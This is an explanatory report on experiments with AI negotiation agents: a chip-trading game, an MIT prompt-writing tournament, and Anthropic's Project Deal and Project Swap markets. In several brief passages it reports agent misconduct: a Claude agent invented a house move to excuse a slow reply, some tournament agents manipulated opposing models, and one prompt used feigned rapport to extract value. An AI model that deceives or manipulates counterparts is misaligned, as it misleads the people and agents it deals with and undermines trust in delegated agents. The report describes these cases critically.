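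In the delegate games, even trades in which neither side used AI had an average joint surplus of 3.110, significantly more than similar trades in the adviser and coach games. Players may have copied the bold trades they saw in the record of past offers. Zhu and colleagues raise a similar possibility, warning that people who met the delegate first could have carried its strategies into later games. If copying explains much of the delegate's advantage, showing players a few good examples before the game might provide some of the same benefit.

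### What a cautious trade may be worth

The filter might also protect people's relationships, which the game doesn't measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people preserve these relationships by keeping to even, cautious trades, and that this could be valuable wherever the same people must cooperate again. Because values are private, the number of chips on each side is the only measure of fairness that both players can check. A swap of three chips for three is therefore easy to recognise as fair. An offer of nine for seven may be better for everyone and still make the other player wonder what the proposer knows.

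This fits the research on subjective value, in which negotiators who felt better after one round earned more in the next. The chip game has hardly any next round, since the players are strangers and each game ends after nine offers, so cautious players give up money with almost no chance to earn it back. The same caution could well be worth more than 90 cents a game to a purchasing manager who deals with one supplier for ten years. This is untested, and a delegate could also learn to offer even trades if its principal wanted them.

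Zhu and colleagues also hid which offers came from an AI so that players would judge the offers on their merits. They concede that the goodwill behind some of the trades may have depended on players not knowing. Someone who knew that software had written an uneven offer might look for a catch. Qian and colleagues raise the opposite danger, that people who recognise a generous AI will ask it for more.

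### Did the people who delegated gain from it?

A person deciding whether to delegate needs to know how it affects their own earnings, but the evidence on this is weaker than the evidence on joint surplus, which is the total for all three players. Players without AI earned an average of 0.179 of the maximum, a third of the group's 0.537. Players in the delegate games earned 0.028 more, with a p-value of 0.067 before correction and 0.20 after.

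People who used the delegate for at least one offer earned 0.201, slightly less than the 0.218 earned by those who never used it for an offer. The gain of 0.022 for the people who delegated could be due to chance (p = 0.148).

Zhu and colleagues estimate that about half of the delegate's benefit went to players who used it and half to players who did not. They compare the delegate to a market maker, a dealer who keeps trade going by constantly offering to buy and sell, because its large proposals gave everyone in the group better opportunities. If this is right, each player would like the others to delegate but has less reason to delegate themselves.

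But players chose whether to use the delegate, and those who went without it may have been better at the game. Some evidence supports this. People who found the games mentally harder earned less, and people who wanted no AI at all reported less mental effort than people who wanted one of the three roles. But if players who skip the AI are simply better, they should also have done well in the adviser games, where they earned only 0.162, less than people without AI. Comparing these groups can't settle the question, because different people may have gone without help in each game.

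Another test provides some evidence against the market-maker idea, but it is not decisive. If the delegate's offers improve everyone's opportunities, a player should earn more when the other two use it more often. Zhu and colleagues found no significant relationship. Each additional AI offer from the other two players was associated with 0.004 more surplus (p = 0.44). They suggest that having some good AI offers in the game matters more than having many.

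Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much people who delegated gained from it. Their adjusted figure is 0.043, about one and a half times the gain from having access alone. The adjustment assumes that one player's choice does not affect another's earnings, which is not true in a trading game. They say that their figure therefore mixes the effect of delegating with the effect of playing against others who delegate.

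The delegate games were a hybrid in which players chose which moves to give to the AI, rather than handing over a whole negotiation by design. Players could not control a move once they had delegated it, but they could take back the next one, and they made about half of the offers and almost three quarters of the replies themselves. The implied score for these games, 0.621, is slightly above the 0.595 for groups made up only of AI. The difference is within the margin of error, and no one tested it, but the experiment gives no reason to think that removing people altogether would have raised the joint surplus further.

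### Why more people wanted the adviser than the delegate

At the end, 107 of the 243 players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, while 52 wanted no AI, 47 chose the delegate and 37 chose the coach. One player who chose the adviser praised its help with difficult decisions and added, "I also like that I still have full control." A player who preferred the delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

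Zhu and colleagues conclude that people give up earnings to keep control. Some may have, but probably few knew they were giving anything up. The instructions deliberately avoided describing the AI as superhuman. Each player tried each role in just one game, and the average difference in earnings between the delegate and the adviser was about 60 cents, when bonuses averaged $4.50. Luck with the chip values could easily hide a difference that small. The reason players gave most often for choosing the adviser was its effectiveness, so many of them may have believed it would earn them the most.

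Algorithm aversion is one of several explanations for why people keep a decision that software might make better. In research that Zhu and colleagues cite, people who saw an algorithm make a small mistake avoided it afterwards, but were willing to use an imperfect one if they could modify its output. The adviser, unlike the delegate, allows this. In the chip game, however, players used the AI for offers at about the same rate from the first round to the last, whereas that use might be expected to fall if mistakes had been driving them away. Use of the AI for replies did fall, but replies were the easier task, so players may just have found that they could manage without it.

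Another explanation is reasonable doubt about an unfamiliar tool. A buyer who has never seen an agent negotiate has little basis for giving it the final word, and asking to see each offer first is an easy way to find out how well it negotiates. Players who trusted AI more before the game did use it more, but the correlation was about 0.25, so trust accounts for only around 6% of the variation in use between players.

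People may also value making the decision themselves, regardless of the result. Economists call the money they give up for this a control premium. The three explanations imply different results if players saw the agent's record before choosing. A good record should reduce doubt, aversion might return with the next visible mistake, and someone who enjoys deciding would keep the adviser anyway. It would be odd to call that last choice an error, since the player would be giving up the 60 cents for something they wanted. Zhu and colleagues do not run this test. They recommend showing users how confident the AI is and what other choices would have earned, and adding a veto window to delegation.

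### Combinations of people and AI in other tasks

The adviser helped the players so little, which is less surprising in light of research on other kinds of work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but significantly worse than the better of people or AI alone.

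*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person does better with AI than without it, from synergy, where the combination beats both the person and the AI working alone. The adviser and coach games show at most a little augmentation, since their scores of 0.543 and 0.563 lie between the 0.537 of people alone and the 0.595 of the AI alone. The delegate games would show synergy if their small lead over the all-AI groups turned out to be real.

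In the pooled experiments, combinations of people and AI did relatively well when the people were better than the AI on their own, but human involvement often lowered performance when the AI was better. This makes sense if a person's main contribution is to overrule the AI, because someone who is worse at the task will also tend to be worse at judging when the AI is wrong. The agent in the chip game was somewhat better than people on average, so conditions there were unfavourable for using it as an adviser.

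According to a press release from MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the researchers work, combinations of humans and AI often fell short in tasks that required a decision and showed more promise in creative ones. Bargaining involves both, since composing an offer is partly creative and answering one is a decision. Players in the chip game used AI about twice as often for offers as for replies.

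The pooled experiments are a limited guide to negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on the website The Living Library, so most of the AI systems tested were older kinds that classify or predict rather than converse. Zhu and colleagues also note that only a few of the experiments gave the AI authority to decide, so the average mainly reflects AI advisers and provides very little evidence about delegates.

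*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer analysis, covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It uses AI agents to find studies, extract their results and keep the averages up to date. On average, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. People gained more from working with AI when the AI was better than they were. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the gain is measured against the person alone, not against the better of the two. If a person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 80 and the two together score 70, the combination scores 10 more than the person but 10 less than the AI.

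Combinations also tended to do better in that analysis when people and AI divided the work into separate parts. The delegate games partly fit this pattern, since either the player or the AI was in charge of each move, whereas with the adviser both worked on the same offer. However, the players had no particular guidance on which moves to delegate, and dividing the work according to who is better at what might have helped more.

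*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the original analysis, attributes its results more to the design of the experiments than to combining people with AI. The reply re-examined all 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had included and found that most gave people little opportunity to learn when to rely on the AI. Synergy was higher in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out, although the reply calls this result tentative. The chip traders could see their own gains, but they had each AI role for only one game, in which they made three offers and answered six. A buyer who has used the same agent for a year might know much better which of its offers to leave alone.

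## A tournament between AI negotiators

Researchers who already knew what held players back in the chip game wrote the instructions for its delegate. A firm or a private buyer would have to supply its own instructions, and a competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives some idea of how much those instructions matter. In February 2025, people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which bargained with one another in 180,098 negotiations. The organisers included Michelle Vaccaro, who led the pooled analysis of people working with AI, and Jared Curhan, whose research on subjective value was the basis for one of the scores.

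### One model with many sets of instructions

Each entrant wrote a prompt telling a language model how to negotiate. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and then 254 of their agents negotiated over a used table in a preliminary round. After seeing the results, entrants could revise their prompts for the final round, in which 197 agents negotiated the sale of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each exercise, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role, so a prompt had to work for both landlord and tenant, for example.

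All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers instructed it to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the entrant's prompt. This instruction makes it easier to trace an agent's results to its prompt. It probably also makes prompts matter more than they would in a commercial product, where the developer's instructions already shape how the agent bargains.

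The furniture sales were only about price, so within the range of prices both sides would accept, one side could gain only what the other gave up. The contracts covered several issues that the two sides valued differently, so both could gain by trading concessions. The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the value the two sides created in the contracts, the subjective value its counterpart reported, and the number of messages it needed.

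| | Table | Chair | Employment | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 64,262 | 38,612 | 38,612 | 38,612 |
| Average agreement rate | 75% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| Lowest and highest agent | 9% and 96% | 40% and 86% | 44% and 84% | 39% and 87% |
| Average value claimed | $37 | $28 | 1,634 points | 1,900 points |
| Average number of messages | 7.4 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 19.9 |

Roughly three in ten of these negotiations ended in an impasse, whereas the newer models that Liang and Xu tested almost always agreed. The tasks were different, so the gap is weak evidence of which models are more agreeable. But every agent in the tournament ran on the same model, and one closed 9% of its table sales while another closed 96% against almost identical opponents. A model's readiness to agree must therefore depend heavily on its instructions.

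### Most of the scores depended on closing the deal

In the contract exercises, two agents that failed to reach a deal got 500 points each, or 1,000 together. A deal gave the pair about 4,290 points in the employment exercise and 5,470 in the rental one. These totals hardly varied from deal to deal. In the employment exercise, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was only 87 points, or 2%. An agent that created more value than its rivals had therefore mostly closed more deals, not better ones.

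Much the same is true of subjective value. Counterparts rated an agent about 5.7 on average when they reached a deal, with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.26 depending on the exercise. Impasses lowered the averages over all negotiations to between 4.4 and 5.1. Apparently, an agent could do little to raise its counterpart's rating beyond reaching a deal.

Two of the organisers' scores therefore largely repeat the agreement rate, and only the value an agent claimed gives a principal different information. It also suggests that some agents made deals they should have refused. In the table sales, each side gained about $50 from a deal on average, so the two gains added up to about $100. If every price had been inside the zone of possible agreement, each gain would have been between $0 and $100, and the standard deviation could not have exceeded $50. It was about $63. Unless the recorded prices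 contain errors, some agents must have accepted terms worse than their best alternative. A few extreme prices could account for this, so the calculation doesn't show how common such deals were.

### What warmth and dominance did to the results

The organisers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warm prompts called for friendliness, sympathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominant ones called for being firm and pursuing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the organisers rated a fifth of the prompts independently, and those ratings agreed well with the model's.

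The next table shows the organisers' estimates, converted into the effect of scoring 50 points higher, which is roughly the difference between a rather cold prompt and a very warm one. "No clear effect" means chance could explain the estimate.

| | Table | Chair | Employment | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 points more warmth** | | | | |
| Value claimed, all negotiations | +$6 | +$3 | +112 points | +226 points |
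| Value claimed when there was a deal | −$6 | no clear effect | −33 points | −90 points |
| **50 points more dominance** | | | | |
| Value claimed, all negotiations | no clear effect | +$3 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Value claimed when there was a deal | no clear effect | +$4 | +28 points | no clear effect |

Warm agents usually got slightly worse terms when they made a deal, but they made enough additional deals to earn more overall. In the rental exercise, for example, an average agent closed 63% of its negotiations. It earned about 2,730 points from each deal and 500 from each impasse, which averages to about 1,900 per negotiation. The estimates imply that an agent 50 points warmer would have earned 90 points less from each deal but closed about 75% of its negotiations, and so would have averaged about 2,100.

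This result depends on how bad an impasse is. If the tenant could rent another flat worth 2,400 points, and both agents bargained as before, the average agent would earn about 2,610 points and the warmer one about 2,580. The warmer agent loses its advantage once the alternative is worth about 2,170 points. A buyer with several good suppliers may therefore want a tougher agent than a buyer with only one.

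In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Walsh quotes Curhan as saying that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with nowhere else to go may put up with cold treatment.

According to Walsh, aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal but were also more likely to end in an impasse. The estimates for the chair and the employment contract support the claim about terms. The impasses seem to have more to do with a lack of warmth than with dominance. The organisers' main analysis found no clear effect of dominance on the agreement rate in any of the four exercises, though a further analysis that accounted for both sides' styles found that dominance on one side reduced agreement in the table sales. Dominant prompts did produce longer conversations, and longer conversations ended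 in impasse more often. The length could be a cause of the impasses or a result of the same difficulties, since talks that are going badly also tend to last longer.

Warm agents also helped their opponents, often more than their own principals. In the table sales, 50 more points of warmth were worth about $6 to the agent's own side and $13.50 to the other side. The opponent also gained more in the other three exercises, though the difference was smaller for the chair. Both sides benefit from the extra deals, but the other side also gets the better terms. Somebody buying a table might not mind this as long as they gain too, but a firm negotiating with a rival might have reason to hesitate before using a warm agent.

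The estimates do not prove that warmth caused these results, because entrants decided how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Warmth and dominance explained about 1% or less of the variation between individual negotiations in the value claimed. The effects look larger in comparisons of agents' averages over hundreds of negotiations. In the rental exercise, the gain of 226 points for the warmer agent is slightly more than the standard deviation between agents, 208 points.

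Walsh reports that many entrants mistakenly assumed a ruthless agent would do best. Between the preliminary and final rounds, the 157 people who took part in both made their agents less warm and more dominant on average, perhaps because they had seen how they ranked against others. A principal who writes an agent's instructions by intuition may well make the same mistake.

### "Therapist 2.0"

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the competition, describes two entries with opposite styles. One, "The Art of the Deal", was prompted to use ruthless tactics and treat fairness as irrelevant. Other agents often walked away, and a failed sale earned nothing, so it did poorly even at claiming value for itself.

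The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" put rapport above everything else and included the line "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist." It also contained instructions to use what the agent learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. According to the business school Católica Lisbon, the agent listened, showed empathy and asked questions to find out what the other side wanted. Its counterparts gave it the best subjective value scores, and it also claimed a great deal of value.

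Questions are particularly useful when a contract covers several issues. Suppose a tenant's agent learns by asking that the landlord worries most about an empty flat. The agent can then offer a two-year stay in return for a lower rent, which the tenant may not mind. An agent that only insists on a lower rent would miss this trade. Across the tournament, agents with warm prompts asked more questions, and asking questions was associated with reaching more deals.

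An agent that is warm but not firm can end up with a worse price. One agent, "Mr. Nice Guy", scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. As the seller of the chair, it opened at $100. The buyer's agent mentioned that a local shop had a similar chair for $120, so the buyer would have saved $20 at the opening price. "Mr. Nice Guy" still came down to $90, then $85, and finally accepted $80 as a gesture of goodwill.

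The instructions for "Therapist 2.0" treated rapport as a way to get information the agent could use. A supplier who spoke openly to a friendly agent and later found out about such instructions might be less open the next time. The tournament could not measure this because its agents had no memory of earlier negotiations.

### "NegoMate" and preparation

The overall winner, "NegoMate", used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Its prompt had the agent prepare using steps much like those in a textbook. The agent first identified its role and its main and secondary aims, then judged how important each issue was to those aims. It set an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, considered what the other side might want and know, and compared several strategies before choosing one.

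The prompt also told the agent not to share these notes with the other side. A model can give away its limit by writing it in a message, and a well-prepared agent has more information to give away.

NegoMate earned more points in the contract exercises than any other agent and ranked in the top 1% for the value it created with its counterparts, who gave it the second-highest subjective value scores in the tournament. The organisers suggest that an agent can prepare more thoroughly and consistently than people, who run out of time and attention. NegoMate repeated its preparation in almost 400 negotiations in each exercise, which no human negotiator could realistically do.

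Reasoning step by step before a negotiation may not remain an advantage over other AI agents. GPT-4o-mini did not do this unless prompted to, but many newer models do it by default. If every agent in a new tournament prepared this way, the winner would need some other advantage. An agent that prepares might still have an advantage over a person who doesn't, but this competition did not test that.

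Some agents also gained by manipulating the opposing model, so anyone choosing an agent to negotiate for them has to consider how well it resists manipulation as well as how well it bargains.

### Setting an agent's personality

Because the entrants chose their own styles, the tournament could not separate the effect of warmth from the effects of everything else in a prompt. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose an experimental method that could do this. Researchers would assign each agent a level of warmth and a level of dominance, then use personality tests, human raters and analysis of its messages to check that it behaves as assigned.

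A simple version might set warmth and dominance each at 20 or 80, giving four kinds of agent, from cold and submissive to warm and dominant. Pairing each kind with every kind on the other side gives 16 combinations. If the instructions were otherwise identical, researchers could attribute differences between the combinations to the assigned traits. They could then repeat the experiment with better or worse alternatives to a deal, and with one issue or several.

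The best personality would still depend on the principal's aims. In Vaccaro and Curhan's method, researchers decide how much weight to give to the agent's own gain, the joint gain and the counterpart's subjective value. A landlord who lets a flat for one summer might put nearly all the weight on the rent, while one who hopes the tenant will stay for ten years has reason to give subjective value more weight. However, Vaccaro and Curhan cite research in which subjective value from one negotiation led to a kind of pride that hurt performance in the next.

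Studies of people conflict on whether warmth helps negotiators. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one in which warm communication led to worse economic results in price bargaining and another in which displays of positive emotion helped negotiators close deals and win concessions. The tournament results may explain the difference, because warmth worsened the terms of many deals but increased the number of deals. A study that measures only prices could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that also counts impasses. Human experiments would have to test this explanation.

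The method relies on agents keeping the personality that researchers assign them. Vaccaro and Curhan argue that an AI agent can stay warm towards a hostile opponent and start the next negotiation unaffected by the last. An agent with no memory will start afresh, but whether it stays warm depends on the model. In the Groningen experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not reliably stick to its role. Vaccaro and Curhan accept that personalities may come out differently in different models, and warn that a step from 60 to 70 on the warmth scale may not change behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80.

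Vaccaro and Curhan's most important warning is that researchers should treat results between AIs as "informative rather than interchangeable" with results between people, because evidence is mixed on whether people react to a warm or dominant AI as they would to a person. They suggest using large experiments between AIs to find promising patterns, then smaller experiments with people to correct them. The warning applies to the tournament, whose results come from one small model bargaining with itself.

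### No human negotiators for comparison

The tournament ranked AI agents against other AI agents, so its scores don't show whether "NegoMate" was better than an experienced human negotiator or worse than a beginner. They also don't show how a person would have fared against these agents. Curhan says in the MIT Sloan release that someone negotiating with an AI may still need to act like a human to succeed, but he is extending a finding about AI agents to people, whom the tournament did not test.

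*PieArena*, a newer benchmark, tests language models against people as well as against themselves and each other, using scenarios from negotiation courses for business students. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* claims that its agents outperform trained students. This is closer to the comparison a principal needs, though students in a course exercise may not bargain as hard as professionals who will have to work under the contract.

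Another problem is that the AI agents filled in the subjective value questionnaire themselves. The organisers tested how well an AI's ratings match a person's, using 228 cases from a separate study in which people had negotiated with other people or with an AI. An AI read each transcript, took the person's perspective and answered the same questions. Its ratings correlated at 0.58 with the person's own, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in people's ratings. The organisers conclude that the patterns in the tournament probably reflect psychological dynamics that would also emerge among people.

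The test supports the narrower claim that a model can partly predict how people feel about a negotiation. The tournament had no human negotiators whose feelings a model could predict. The near-constant ratings after a deal are another reason for doubt, since people's feelings would presumably vary more with the price they got. Asking suppliers directly would be a better way for a firm to learn whether they will come back.

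The entrants may also have been better at writing instructions than most people who would use an AI negotiator. The Program on Negotiation, a research consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts, says they included negotiation experts, students and faculty. In the final round, 37% reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and almost all had used AI before. Entrants could also watch their agents bargain, then revise their prompts before the final round.

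Even in this group some prompts failed badly, such as the one whose agent closed 9% of its table sales. A person who types two sentences before sending out an agent might do worse than the average entrant. A large firm can avoid this by having an expert write and test one prompt for thousands of negotiations, which gives it an advantage over anyone who has to write their own. It is uncertain how large that advantage would be outside a tournament, since users' instructions mattered little in a later market where AI agents traded for employees.

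## Two markets in which AI agents traded for employees

The first market ran for one week in December 2025 at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees let AI agents sell things they no longer wanted and buy things from their colleagues. In September 2026 the company published the results of a second market, in which agents swapped books. In both markets the agents first had to find out what their principals wanted, whereas the agents in the chip game and the tournament started out knowing what each result was worth to their side.

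### A week of second-hand trading

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they hoped to buy and what they would pay, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a prompt for that person's agent. One employee, Rowan, asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent haggled in character. Each participant had a budget of $100 and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

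The agents traded in a channel on Slack, an office messaging service. Software called on them in random order, and on its turn each agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary sentences. In one exchange, Rowan's agent was looking for a bicycle, and an agent for another employee, Celine, suggested about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. Rowan's agent pointed out its faults and offered $55, Celine's agent countered with $65, and they agreed. Rowan and Celine did not have to approve the price and could not have stopped the deal. Anthropic says in a footnote that this full delegation does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

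In the one market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. At most about 37% of the listings sold, but the agreement rate is the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, which could be different. For example, if three agents bid for a lamp, one of them gets it, and nobody bids for an old keyboard, half of the listings have sold but only one negotiation in three has ended in a deal. To calculate an agreement rate for Project Deal, we would need to know how many negotiations the agents started. Many of the unsold items may never have attracted an offer. Money was also limited, since the budgets totaled $6,900 and 500 items at the average price of about $20 would have cost $10,000.

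### Four versions of the same market

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and interview answers. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants could watch runs A and B on Slack, but they did not know that only run A's deals would take effect or that the models differed.

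In runs B and C, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a model. This avoids a problem of the chip game, where the players who chose to delegate may have differed from those who didn't. The researchers also compared each person's number of deals in the two runs. Someone with Haiku in run B and Opus in run C had the same bike, limits and instructions in both, so a difference that recurs across many such people is probably due to the model. Only people whose model changed can contribute to this comparison, which would be about half of the participants.

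Anthropic reports these differences between Opus and Haiku:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that both models sold | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus was the seller's agent | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus was the buyer's agent | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

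The $3.64 estimate is based on 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed run and a Haiku agent sold in the other. The last two estimates use all four runs and account for the models on both sides. A gain of around $2.50 is about a fifth of the median price of $12.

The additional deals are the most certain result. The agents made 782 deals across the four runs, and each deal involves two people, so the average participant took part in about 5.7 per run. Two more is a large increase. But some of the additional deals may otherwise have gone to people with Haiku. If an Opus agent reaches a buyer first, a Haiku agent selling a similar lamp loses the sale, and the gap between them widens without any increase in the total number of deals. Run A, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199. So an office that gave everybody the better model would not necessarily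 see more trade.

The price estimates need more caution. Models were assigned at random, but only items that sold have a price, and those items were not randomly chosen. Anthropic warns that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. A seller might not care whether an extra $2.68 came from a keener buyer or better haggling, but the figure does not measure bargaining skill alone.

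The raw averages are more misleading. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents used Opus. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 that the researchers attribute to the buyer's model, so these pairs were probably also trading different goods. The most striking examples show price gaps seven or eight times the average. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent got $38 from the same buyer, and a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus opened at $60 for the ruby and Haiku at $40, so much of that gap existed before any haggling.

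### When both sides have the better agent

The estimates imply that if both sides move from Haiku to Opus, the seller's upgrade raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, a net increase of 23 cents. A better agent therefore gets its side a better price only while the other side has a worse one. Once everyone has upgraded, they trade at roughly the original prices, but both sides pay for the more expensive model.

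A participant who made five trades during the week would have been only about $13 worse off with Haiku than with Opus. But the experiment assigned the weaker agent at random. In ordinary commerce, people with lower incomes might consistently have weaker agents and lose a little on every purchase.

Michelle Vaccaro, who led the tournament described above, raised this concern with the Financial Times, according to the Swedish business news site Realtid (*AI ska förhandla din lön*, "AI will negotiate your salary"). She said that capable models could give bargaining skills to people who could never afford a representative, but that the gap could widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also lists greater inequality among the risks of markets where agents trade too fast and too often for people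 to oversee them directly. Project Deal produced a gap with two models from the same company trading among colleagues, which suggests that a gap can arise without a dishonest agent or a hostile counterpart.

### Why few people noticed a worse deal

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs, still without saying which was real, and asked them to rate their deals and rank the runs. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both parties, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. On another seven-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction with individual deals about 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be chance. They ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11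 their Haiku run.

The owner of the broken bike wanted to get rid of it, and $38 probably seemed acceptable compared with the lowest price they had in mind. The sale looks bad only to someone who knows that the same buyer paid $65 for it in a parallel market. These participants could have compared the prices, but they typically differed by two or three dollars, across a handful of items that changed from run to run.

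Some of the 11 who preferred their Haiku run may have been right, because they were ranking whole bundles. A Haiku agent that overpaid by $2 for a book its principal loved may have served that person better than an Opus agent that got a bargain on something dull. The lower prices are real losses, but people also cared about which items they got.

The survey could also have missed some discontent. Anthropic describes the ends of the fairness scale only as unfair to "one party" and unfair to "the other". If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer, Haiku's bad sales would have pulled the average down and its bad purchases would have pushed it up, leaving it close to 4. If 1 meant unfair to the person answering, both would have pulled it down. Separate averages for sales and purchases would show whether the ratings had offset each other.

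A simpler weakness of the ranking question is that 28 people are too few. At least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus run for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of all users would prefer the better agent's results, a sample of this size would fail to show it about half the time. The 17 to 11 split is equally consistent with people noticing nothing and with a modest preference for Opus. Anthropic says the experiment was not designed to examine this closely. We can conclude that the losses were not obvious to the people who suffered them, which is worrying, but we can't conclude that nobody could notice them.

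### The second snowboard

When participants met to exchange their goods, one man found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it slightly uncanny that Claude had inferred his taste so accurately. The agent lacked only the information that he already had that snowboard. A short interview about what someone wants to buy and sell can easily leave out what they own and plan to keep.

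The agent may have bargained well and gotten an excellent price, and a mandate that only capped spending would have allowed the purchase. He would presumably have refused at once if the agent had asked him before closing the deal. Because there was no approval step, he lost part of his budget and was left with a snowboard to sell.

Approving the deals would have taken little of anyone's time. If both sides had to confirm each of the 186 deals, that would make 372 confirmations, or five or six per person over the week. Reading everything the agents wrote would take much longer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. A request that shows only the item and the price avoids most of that reading, but it hides how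 the agent reached the deal. Someone who saw only the agreed date for a one-day loan of an employee's dog, for example, would not have known that an agent had excused a slow reply by inventing a house move. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online.

A principal can also only stop a mistake they recognise. The man would have recognised the snowboard, but the bike's owner might well have approved a sale at $38. An approval step therefore protects people much better from an agent that has misunderstood what they want than from one that bargains badly.

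### Tough instructions, ordinary prices

Participants could choose their agent's negotiating style. One asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another, Mark, wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. To see whether the style mattered, the researchers had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Sellers who told their agents to negotiate aggressively got about $6 more for the items they sold. But these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and once the researchers accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive instructions had no clear effect on whether an item sold, and buyers who gave them paid no less than others. People chose their own negotiating style, so this comparison was not randomised, unlike the comparison of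 models.

Instructions mattered much more in the tournament, where entrants wrote and revised whole prompts. A remark about style in a ten-minute chat gives an agent much less guidance. Another possible explanation is that Opus and Haiku bargain in much the same way whatever tone they adopt. Anthropic does not think the agents were ignoring their instructions, and the behavior of Rowan's cowboy agent, which wept over the folding bike and tipped its hat, supports this.

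This matters for user agency because setting an agent's style may feel like control. Someone who reads a transcript in which their agent talks tough would be right to think it is following orders, but could easily conclude that it is also getting them a better price.

### Books for a summer holiday

The second market did not use money. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), which the company calls a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices (201 people, according to Realtid) each brought in a book they wanted to give away. Each talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent onto a trading floor to pitch the book, haggle and swap it with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

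A swap has no price that could make up for a bad choice. As in the chip game, all of the joint surplus comes from moving things to the people who value them more, so an agent that has misunderstood what its reader values cannot find that surplus.

Anthropic tested this understanding directly. Participants ranked ten books by how much they interested them, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with the agent's. The agent and the person preferred the same book in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27 pairs. Random guessing would give 50%.

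Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair. It is still a weak basis for acting on somebody's behalf, because the agent gets the order wrong in about two pairs out of five. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, is 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If the errors are random, a rough calculation suggests that the agent's first choice among the ten books would on average be about the person's fourth, compared with between fifth and sixth for a book picked at random.

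The percentage counts every mistake equally, but mixing up someone's fifth and sixth choices does little harm, while mixing up the first and tenth could leave them with the book they wanted least. We shouldn't expect any agent to reach 100%, since people asked to rank the same ten books a week later would probably change a few places. We also can't tell from the figure whether five minutes was too short or Claude asked the wrong questions. Repeating the test after a twenty-minute chat would help to separate these explanations.

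### Good traders with the wrong list

Anthropic found that the agents traded well. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants.

Suppose an agent holds a cookbook and another agent offers a thriller for it. The agent accepts if it thinks its reader would prefer the thriller. If it judges such pairs correctly 61% of the time, it will make the wrong choice in 39 cases out of 100, however skilfully it bargains. Making the agent more persuasive without improving its ranking would just help it get books its reader doesn't want. The agent in the snowboard purchase also lacked information about its buyer. It was right about his taste but didn't know what he already owned.

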